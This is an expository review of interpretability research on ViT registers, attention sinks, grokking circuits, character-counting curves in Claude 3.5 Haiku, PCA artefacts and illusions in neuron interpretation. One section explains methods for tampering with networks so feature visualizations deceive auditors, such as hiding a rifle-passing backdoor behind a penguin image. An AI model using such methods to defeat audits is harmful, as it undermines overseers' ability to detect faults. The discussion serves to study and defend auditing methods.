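If the model needs scratch space, adding tokens that belong to no patch should move the outliers out of the image patches. Darcet and colleagues called these extra tokens registers, after the small memory units in a processor. Their starting values are learned and are the same for every image. They pass through all the layers, and the model discards them at the end. An earlier language model, the Memory Transformer, had used similar tokens to improve translation.

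The team trained three models from scratch, with and without registers. With registers, the spots disappeared and no patch had an outlying norm. In DINOv2, the long vectors moved to the registers. A probe on a register identified aircraft with 71.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 73.3 per cent for an outlier in the model without registers. A single register removed the visible spots, but the team used four in most experiments, which added less than 2 per cent to the computation.

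They also measured dense prediction, which requires an output for every pixel, and object discovery with LOST. The table shows each result without and then with registers. Higher is better, except for depth error.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error | Objects located (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
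| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The gains in dense prediction were small, but object discovery improved greatly in two of the three models. LOST starts from a patch that resembles few others and builds a region around it, so a few very unusual background patches could easily mislead it. The third model, OpenCLIP, got slightly worse at object discovery. For that model, LOST used the "values", the vectors that attention heads copy from each position, and these showed no spots even without registers.

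The hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, since the outliers might have remained in the image tokens and the registers gone unused. The result shows that tokens outside the image can do the same job as the outliers. It doesn't show that this job is storage, because extra tokens would also help if the model's computation only required a few very large values in some token.

### The neurons that place the outliers

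Darcet and colleagues had to train new models to get rid of the spots. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, instead looked for the components that create them. In a version of OpenCLIP, the norms of the outlier patches jumped after the layer 6 MLP, and the class token's attention to those patches rose soon afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP had consistently high activations at the outliers. When each neuron's activations were plotted over the image, they matched the map of norms almost exactly.

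To test whether these "register neurons" cause the outliers, the researchers took each neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. Both the outlier and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. The researchers could also arrange the spots in the shape of a heart. The same operation on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even with the register neurons' high values, so the effect depends on which neurons are active as well as how strongly. Register neurons have very large output weights in the same few dimensions of the vector.

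The researchers then added an extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the activations there. This "test-time register" cleaned up the maps without retraining. In a large DINOv2 model, it raised the share of objects located on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, while trained registers reached 56.2 per cent. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent, so the model depends on whatever produces the spots, even though they are a defect in the map.

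Adding an empty token is not enough by itself. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot-control model, reports that newly added registers barely changed early in further training and left the outliers in place. The model's developers had to move the outliers by editing its parameters.

Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. They moved the outliers onto the patches containing the text, which cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent. Painting over the text cut it to 7.6 per cent. This is better evidence than the probes provide that becoming an outlier erases a patch's own content, because the researchers chose patches whose content mattered.

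### Storage or somewhere to put attention

Language models have a similar phenomenon called attention sinks, in which a few tokens receive much of the attention regardless of the text's content. For example, idle induction heads attend to the start of the text. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), these tokens are typically first words, punctuation-like delimiters, or words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

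One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend somewhere. It can attend to a position from which it copies almost nothing. This would explain OpenCLIP's results with LOST, where the outliers attract attention but barely show up in the values. If so, a bright spot can mean that a head is adding almost nothing, and the token there doesn't need to store anything.

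*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that very large activations act as constant biases in vision transformers too. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, they all appeared in the same register. *SINDER* (2024) more directly disputes the idea that outlier tokens store information. It finds that the outlier vectors in DINOv2 are almost the same for different images, and concludes that they contain essentially no information about the input, local or global.

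That conclusion is too strong, because a token without such information could not identify aircraft 79 per cent of the time. Both findings can be true if each vector has a large constant part and a small part that varies. Suppose the constant part has length 300, and each image adds a part of length 30 at right angles to it and to the other images' parts. The similarity between the vectors for two images is then

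300² / (300² + 30²) ≈ 0.99

which is an angle of only about 8 degrees. The vectors look nearly identical, but a linear probe can ignore the constant part and read the rest.

The two roles can also belong to different tokens. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) used probes to classify images from individual registers in an image generator. Probes on the registers with the highest norms were about 2 per cent accurate, while probes on some registers with moderate norms reached about 90 per cent. A high norm is therefore a poor sign of stored information, at least in that model.

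The most thorough replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), supports the original probes. In the largest DINOv2 model, outliers were again worse than ordinary patches for predicting position and better for classifying images. Outliers also beat ordinary patches at classification by about ten percentage points in smaller versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. The pattern did not hold in two designs that process images at several scales. In one of these, PVT, outliers were worse for classification but predicted position perfectly.

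Baxevanakis and colleagues also gave a DINOv2 classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch. Accuracy did not improve for two of the three model sizes and barely changed for the third. The registers therefore seem to duplicate information the model has elsewhere, so it is less clear why the model would need to store it there.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the roles of the two kinds of token with sparse autoencoders. They report that register features represent high-level concepts and outlier features mostly represent texture and background. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity of the model's output to the original by 48 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for outlier features. But they used the small DINOv2 model, in which Darcet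 and colleagues found no outliers, and took as outliers the 2.37 per cent of patches with the highest norms. Removing the five *least* active register features also reduced similarity by 47 per cent, so we can learn little about the concepts from this result. Varma and colleagues think the damage comes from disrupting a general stabilising function.

There is strong evidence that these models need the large activations and that the affected patches lose their own content, but weaker evidence that the models retrieve what the outliers store. A direct test would swap the variable part of the outlier vectors between two images, leave the large constant part unchanged, and check whether the predictions change to match the swapped information.

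### When a clean map still misleads

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that the long vectors are a late symptom of another problem. They calculated the similarity between each patch's final vector and the class token's, then counted how often the most similar patch lay inside a box around the main object. It did so in 42.7 per cent of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5 per cent for one with registers, and 68.4 per cent for ResNet, a convolutional network. DINO scored only 45.3 per cent despite its clean attention maps.

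They call the cause "lazy aggregation". Training rewards the model only for describing the whole image, and attention lets information spread from the object to the much more numerous background patches. Restricting every layer's attention to nearby patches in a small model raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, as they had predicted, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. When they instead built the class token from selected patches, the standard model's score rose to 55.1 per cent and the long vectors disappeared.

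This is consistent with Darcet and colleagues' claim that background patches hold information about the whole image, but it is evidence that registers don't fully fix the problem. If registers had taken over all of that information, the background patches should have become less similar to the class token.

Bright spots and long vectors do not always coincide. Baxevanakis and colleagues found prominent spots in the attention maps of the large DINOv2 model where the final vectors were not unusually long. This may be because they measured vectors from the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found that norms in this model drop in that layer, and used the layer before it to identify outliers.

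Removing a spot may make the map easier to read without changing the model's behavior much. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in models with full attention that answer questions about images, removing a sink from the image shifted its attention to a sink in the text rather than to the object the question was about. The answers stayed nearly the same.

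## Circles and curves in plots of model representations

Researchers identified the long vectors behind the bright spots by measuring each vector's norm. To see how a set of vectors is arranged, they usually project the vectors onto a few principal components and plot the result. Some of these plots contain neat circles and spirals, and one circle led researchers to two different algorithms.

### What a projection keeps

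A principal-component plot shows only the few directions along which the vectors vary most, so two vectors that are far apart in the full space can appear at the same point. These directions aren't necessarily the ones the network relies on most. The plot can therefore show a large difference that later layers don't use and omit a smaller one that they depend on.

Very different datasets can also have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with a single bell-shaped cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The components describe the single cloud completely, but for the dinosaur they leave out the most important fact, that all the points lie along one continuous line.

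### A circle that appears with generalisation

Modular addition works like the arithmetic of clocks, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network trained on it receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Each number has its own embedding, a vector that starts out random and changes during training.

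In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on this task with p = 53 and embeddings of 256 numbers. The network showed grokking, meaning it got the training examples right early but only much later began to solve sums outside the training set. The researchers plotted the first two principal components of the embeddings at several stages. The early plots had no visible structure, but by the time the network had generalised perfectly, the 53 points formed a circle.

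A simpler model suggests why structure would help. It adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a second network, the decoder. Suppose the task is ordinary addition and the embeddings satisfy

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 must then answer 14 for 5 + 9, even if that sum was not in the training data. Liu and colleagues counted how many such equalities held in the learned embeddings and used the count to predict the simple model's accuracy quite well.

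The evidence from the transformer is weaker, because it is mostly that the circle appeared at around the time the network generalised. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, no projection is certain to reveal structure, so an early plot without a circle doesn't prove that the embeddings were disordered. They also calculated how many dimensions the embeddings effectively occupied. Over 100 training runs, this number rose until the networks generalised and then fell sharply. This measurement is useful support because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a shape. Neither the plots nor the measurement shows what the network does with the circle.

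### From periodic patterns to an algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network does. They trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30 per cent of all possible pairs. According to the contribution notes, Tom Lieberum found a "surprising periodicity" inside the model, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm. It is unclear from the notes whether Lieberum first saw the periodicity in a plot, but it is easy to see in one. When the researchers drew a heat map of a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, the same pattern repeated at regular intervals.

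They then applied a Fourier transform directly to the embedding weights. This transform rewrites a sequence of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably strong, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency corresponds to a circle on which the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The embeddings therefore contain several circles in different planes, and a two-dimensional plot can show only one of them.

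Writing w for 2πk/113, the proposed algorithm is as follows:

1. The embeddings supply cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.
2. The attention and neuron layers multiply and combine these, using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos w(a+b−c), which equals 1 when c is correct.
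4. The network adds up these values over the five frequencies.

The last step matters because a single wave barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one. At any one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. But the closest wrong answers differ between frequencies, so the correct answer scores clearly higher than the others once the network adds the waves together.

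To test the algorithm, the researchers replaced or removed parts of the network:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron layer that the algorithm uses | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the key components from the output | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

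Assigning equal probability to every answer would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also hurt performance considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is much stronger evidence than the periodic heat maps, because the experiments tested whether the proposed components were necessary and sufficient, and the predictions came from explicit formulas.

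Understanding the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues measure when it formed. They tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on its training data without them. By these measures, the circuit developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. A circle can therefore be growing before it is visible in a plot of the top two components, perhaps because the memorised material varies more. This may explain the early plots by Liu and colleagues, although they studied a different network.

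### Two algorithms with the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks with circular embeddings do modular addition with a different algorithm from these trigonometric identities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the identities as the algorithm that researchers recover from networks that have grokked the task.

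The first method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, adds numbers by adding their angles on a circle. For addition modulo 12, the numbers are 30 degrees apart. To compute 5 + 9, the method adds 150 degrees for 5 and 270 degrees for 9, which gives 420 degrees, or 60 after subtracting a full turn. The number at 60 degrees is 2, the correct answer.

The second method, the pizza, averages the two points instead. Their coordinates are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), so the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 210 degrees at a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Doubling that direction gives 420 degrees, which is again 60, and the answer is again 2. But the distance from the centre depends on the gap between the inputs. For angles θ and φ, it is

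|cos((θ − φ)/2)|

The table shows what happens for four pairs that all add up to 2:

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 180°, 240° | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 150°, 270° | 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 120°, 300° | 60° | None | 0 |

All the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and the points close to that line form two opposite slices, which give the pizza method its name. The pizza method cannot compute 4 + 10, because 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the circle and every pair of opposite points has the same midpoint, the centre.

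The clock method has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. The pizza method needs only an average and some absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. It doubles the angle using the rough approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed at a constant value, so that it could only add the embeddings together. Both learned all the sums, and both produced circles when plotted. The following measurements told them apart:

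| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry compares how small changes to the first and second embeddings affect the output. In the pizza algorithm, the output depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, so the effects are the same. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same gap, relative to its overall variation. It is low if the score depends mainly on the gap, as expected for the pizza algorithm.

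The symmetry result is not very surprising, because a network that only adds its inputs can do little to treat them differently. Keeping only one circle in the embeddings was a more telling test. The constant-attention network was then right 32.8 per cent of the time overall and never right at certain gaps, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. With only one circle kept, the pizza formula also explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

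The constant-attention network compensated for the pizza's weakness by using several circles. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The network also had three extra circles with twice the spacing, on which numbers that were opposite on the first three are neighbours. With all six circles, it answered every sum correctly. The extra circles were visible in the embeddings but contributed little to the final predictions.

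The network that Nanda and colleagues studied still seems to use the clock. It had ordinary attention, and the clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. If those scores had followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula could have explained only about 81 per cent. (The pizza's extra factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the share is (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or 8/π².) But a circle in another network's embeddings is not enough to conclude that it uses the same mechanism.

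Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

By a strict numerical criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks in these experiments had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings that formed a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the workings of these networks for later study. The proportions would probably differ for standard transformers, because the researchers trained many of the networks with weakened attention.

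### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These networks only perform addition, but *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines a curve inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Many texts in a model's training data have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, the model has to determine how many characters the line already contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. But its input consists of tokens, which don't come with character counts.

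In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last one, which ends with "also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. If the text refers to the element with atomic number 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits.

Before finding the curve, the researchers tried probes and activation interventions, with poor results, because they didn't yet know which quantities the model kept separate. They then used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. It produced dozens of features related to line breaks, but the passages that activated these features didn't make the differences between them obvious. The researchers could make sense of the features only after they re-wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted tuning curves against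 the character count.

Ten features each responded to a different range of the character count, such as 35 to 55, with wider ranges further along the line. Usually about two were active at once, one weakening as the next strengthened. This pattern resembles the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, and it suggested to the researchers that the features were pieces of one continuous curve.

The researchers drew this curve by averaging the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and projecting the 150 averages onto their principal components. The first six components contained 95 per cent of the variation. The first three show something like a helix, and the next three show a more complicated twist. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, which could easily lead someone to conclude mistakenly that the model stores the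 count along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve is a sensible compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for every count. A straight line would require either enormous activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, while separate dimensions would take up 150 dimensions for one number. A curve folded into six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing such large activations or so many dimensions.

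### How attention heads compare the counts

The model keeps a second curve for the width of the line, which it stores at the newline tokens. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two curves. If cᵢ is the vector for a count of i characters and vₖ the vector for a line width of k, the head's attention score includes

cᵢᵀ Q vₖ

where Q is the head's fixed matrix for comparing positions. Before this comparison, the two vectors are only loosely aligned, with a similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when i equals k. The head's weights rotate the curves so that the similarity is close to 1 when k is slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

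One boundary head cannot distinguish all the distances that matter, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs does distinguish them. The researchers report that they predicted the additional heads after finding the first one. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, a boundary taken from the plot ranked a position that needed a line break above one that did not 91 per cent of the time.

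Several interventions support this account. Removing the character-count subspace from an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. The researchers compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. In the "aluminum" example, they also changed the apparent count from 42 to another value c with

a ← a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where a is the activation vector and μ the average for each count. Changing only the six plotted dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line. They got similar results by editing the number of characters remaining.

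Some of the heads that help to count attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of a newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols used in code. Strings that drew away more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence that the heads matter, because a general effect of inserting nonsense would not follow that pattern.

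The results from editing single values are less general because they come from one example sentence. The account also leaves out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of line-breaking features in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, where outside researchers can look for the same mechanism.

### Waves that come from smooth data

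A helix in a principal-component plot is less remarkable than it looks, because principal component analysis can produce waves from data that do not oscillate. Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* shows that this happens when the data change smoothly over time or space, or contain copies of one signal shifted by different amounts. Dyer and Kording wrote their article as a commentary on that paper.

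The reason is mathematical. Suppose that the similarity between the vectors at positions i and j depends only on the distance between them, so that it equals s(i − j), and that the positions form a ring. The principal components are then the patterns that this table of similarities merely rescales. A wave of any frequency ω that fits the ring is such a pattern:

Σⱼ s(i − j) cos ωj = [ Σ_d s(d) cos ωd ] cos ωi

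The same holds for sin ωj. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar connection between principal components and Fourier waves for physical systems that look the same from every position. If the data are smooth, the slowest waves have the largest variance, so they are the first principal components. Plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine gives a circle.

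On an open line, such as counts from 1 to 150, the first two components are often close to cos θ and cos 2θ, with θ running from 0 to 180 degrees. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot is a parabola, and further components add more loops. A row of neurons that each respond to only one range of counts would be enough to produce these curves, even if nothing in the data repeats.

To test whether waves in a plot reflect a real oscillation, researchers can run the same analysis on artificial data that are equally smooth but contain no oscillation. If the same shapes appear, they are not evidence of anything more than smoothness. Shuffling the order of the data doesn't test this, because it destroys the smoothness along with any real oscillation, and the waves disappear either way. Researchers can also look for the oscillation in the original weights or activations, at frequencies that smoothness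 would not favour, and intervene to see whether the network depends on it.

The circles in modular addition pass these tests fairly well, although none of the three studies set out to exclude this artefact. Liu and colleagues applied the same projection to the same network earlier in training and found no circle. The embeddings start random, so any similarity between neighbouring numbers has to come from training. Nanda and colleagues found their frequencies directly in the weights, without principal components, and the waves were not the slow ones that smoothness would produce. At k = 52, for example, consecutive numbers are 166 degrees apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle. Their ablations and the single-circle experiments of Zhong and colleagues also show that the networks use these waves.

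The character-count curve is more vulnerable to the problem because a model would naturally represent 41 and 42 characters in similar ways. The paper's main text does not compare the curve with smooth artificial data. The random-subspace and random-head controls instead test whether the model uses this part of its activations in particular.

In effect, though, Gurnee and colleagues accept that the ripples are generic. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelling the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve. They also show mathematically that fitting a smooth set of similarities into a few dimensions creates ripples. They take this as evidence that the model has found an efficient arrangement. But the helix would also look much the same for many other smoothly varying quantities, so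 we can learn little about counting in particular from its shape.

The ripples also appear in the similarities between the crosscoder's feature directions, so they are not just a product of the plot. The interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional space to determine where to break lines, but they don't isolate the finer twists. Researchers could test whether the twists matter by flattening only the later components, keeping the counts in the same order, and measuring whether the model's line breaks become less accurate.

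## How pictures of internals mislead

A projection can turn almost any smoothly varying data into a rippled curve. Grids of top examples and optimised images can also mislead, and viewers make mistakes too. Interventions are the usual way to check a doubtful picture, but even they can have the predicted effect for a different reason than the picture suggests.

### One neuron, three meanings

BERT, a language model from Google, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the meaning of single entries in this vector, which they call neurons, by listing the sentences that gave each entry its highest values.

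The top-activating sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns would have supported a confident label. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, including ones by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In a sample of online novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

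To find out how common this was, the researchers used four text collections containing 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

| Ten sentences shown | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
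|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a randomly chosen neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns are real, since the top sentences clearly have more in common than random ones do. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. A convincing list of top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

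Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT places similar sentences close together, with each collection mostly occupying its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection are often neighbours, so they resemble one another in some way. In another collection, the furthest sentences are in a different region and share something else. Consistent with this, sets with a pattern scored more than twice as high on a measure of local similarity as sets without one.

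Some directions have a more stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four collections. Chance would produce about 1.7 per cent in one collection and almost none in all four.

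The problem may be worse in BERT than in InceptionV1. BERT's "neurons" are entries in its output vector, with no activation function such as ReLU to set each one apart, so there is less reason to expect each entry to have its own meaning. Repeating the search on other datasets and including random directions are controls that take little enough effort to use in any study.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly guards against the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and checks that the top prompts for each neuron come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Two parts is a weak requirement, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. The check also covers only the strongest activations.

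### Manipulated feature visualizations

Optimised images don't depend on a choice of dataset, but they look very different from the photographs a network was trained on. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues used this difference to build networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

In one example, they wanted a unit A that responds to photographs of feathers but whose visualization shows a doughnut. They took InceptionV1's existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of an optimisation run. They then connected these with three new units:

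B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives F = 20 and D = 3. Since E is 1, B is 0 and C is 20, so A behaves like the feather unit. During optimisation E is 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D. The optimiser therefore draws a doughnut.

Researchers built a circuit around a classifier that distinguished optimised images from photographs with 99.49 per cent accuracy. They used it to rearrange the visualizations of InceptionV1's entire last layer, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. A second method needs no classifier, because optimised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that are inactive at the activation levels photographs reach and dominate above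 them. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

An auditor who inspected the architecture could find these extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid adding any by retraining the existing weights. An attacker who knows how the optimiser chooses its starting image also knows roughly where the search will begin. Between there and a chosen target image t, the researchers train the neuron's activation a(x) to satisfy

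∇a(x) = γ(t − x)

where γ is a positive constant. The direction of steepest increase then always points towards the target. A second term in the training keeps the activations for real images close to their original values.

They applied this to the "wolf spider" neuron in ResNet-50, using a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball as the target. The new visualization had the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole composition. The neuron still distinguished wolf spiders almost perfectly, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent. They also built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. They then made the visualization of its assault-rifle feature look like a penguin, which would hide the fault from an auditor who relied on visualizations.

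Dataset examples exposed both manipulations. About nine in ten of the rifle feature's top 100 images and about seven in ten of the spider neuron's stayed the same, and no penguins appeared among the rifle feature's top images. This defence requires suitable test images, and an attacker may target it too. Geirhos and colleagues cite separate work that manipulated the top dataset examples while leaving the visualizations unchanged.

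### Networks that nobody tampered with

The manipulations by Geirhos and colleagues prove that a visualization can be completely wrong, but they don't show how often this happens in normal training. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the manipulations assume a developer with bad intent, and that most developers have none. Tampering is still a concern for an auditor who has reason to distrust the developer, and the paper's other two arguments don't depend on it.

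One of these is an experiment on an unmodified InceptionV1. If an optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. The researchers made ten optimised images for each of ten categories and compared their activations with those of photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The optimised images scored close to 0 for about the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

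The unfamiliarity of the images doesn't fully explain this. In all but the last few layers, photographs from a dataset that shares no categories with ImageNet still resembled other photographs of their own category more than the optimised images resembled photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but this goes further than their experiment, which tested only output units. Curve detectors are much closer to the input, and their optimised images agreed with the evidence from photographs, drawn curves and weights. An optimised image may also show the right parts but repeat them all over the picture in strange colours, which would change early activations. The experiment still weakens the claim that optimisation isolates what causes a neuron to respond, because what causes its response to an optimised image may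 not cause its response to a photograph.

Passing this test would not guarantee a good visualization either. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit that detects only grass might have a visualization of a cow on grass. That image would activate the network much as the photographs do, but it would still wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

The other argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the image that produces each, and wants to predict its activation for a new image. Consider two units along a line from the lowest image to the highest:

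| Position on the line | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | 1 |
| End | 1 | 1 |

The two units have the same visualizations, but halfway along they differ as much as possible. Any prediction made there from the visualizations will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, which is no better than always guessing 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that for any unit and any method of interpreting its visualizations, there is another unit with the same visualizations for which the method's largest error is at least half the range of activations. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions known to be piecewise linear or monotonic. Visualizations are guaranteed to be enough only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

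The theorem assumes that the viewer knows only the two extremes and judges a prediction by its worst error on any possible image. It doesn't show that typical trained units are unpredictable, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. People can predict some responses from such images better than chance, which the theorem allows. Researchers also usually have more evidence than the two extremes. A tuning curve, for example, would distinguish the two units in the table. The theorem is therefore a good reason to follow the paper's advice and use visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

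### What the viewer adds

The BERT annotators also saw patterns in randomly drawn sentences, in 19 of 58 cases (about a third) when each annotator is counted separately. Even if the top sentences for each of BERT's 768 neurons were no more alike than random ones, two annotators would agree on a pattern for more than 100 neurons, and a researcher could report those patterns in good faith.

Geirhos and colleagues quote a 2015 warning by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that units like those researchers pick by hand "may be the exception rather than the rule". The remedy is to choose neurons at random and report how many made no sense, as the CLIP researchers did for their sample of 50.

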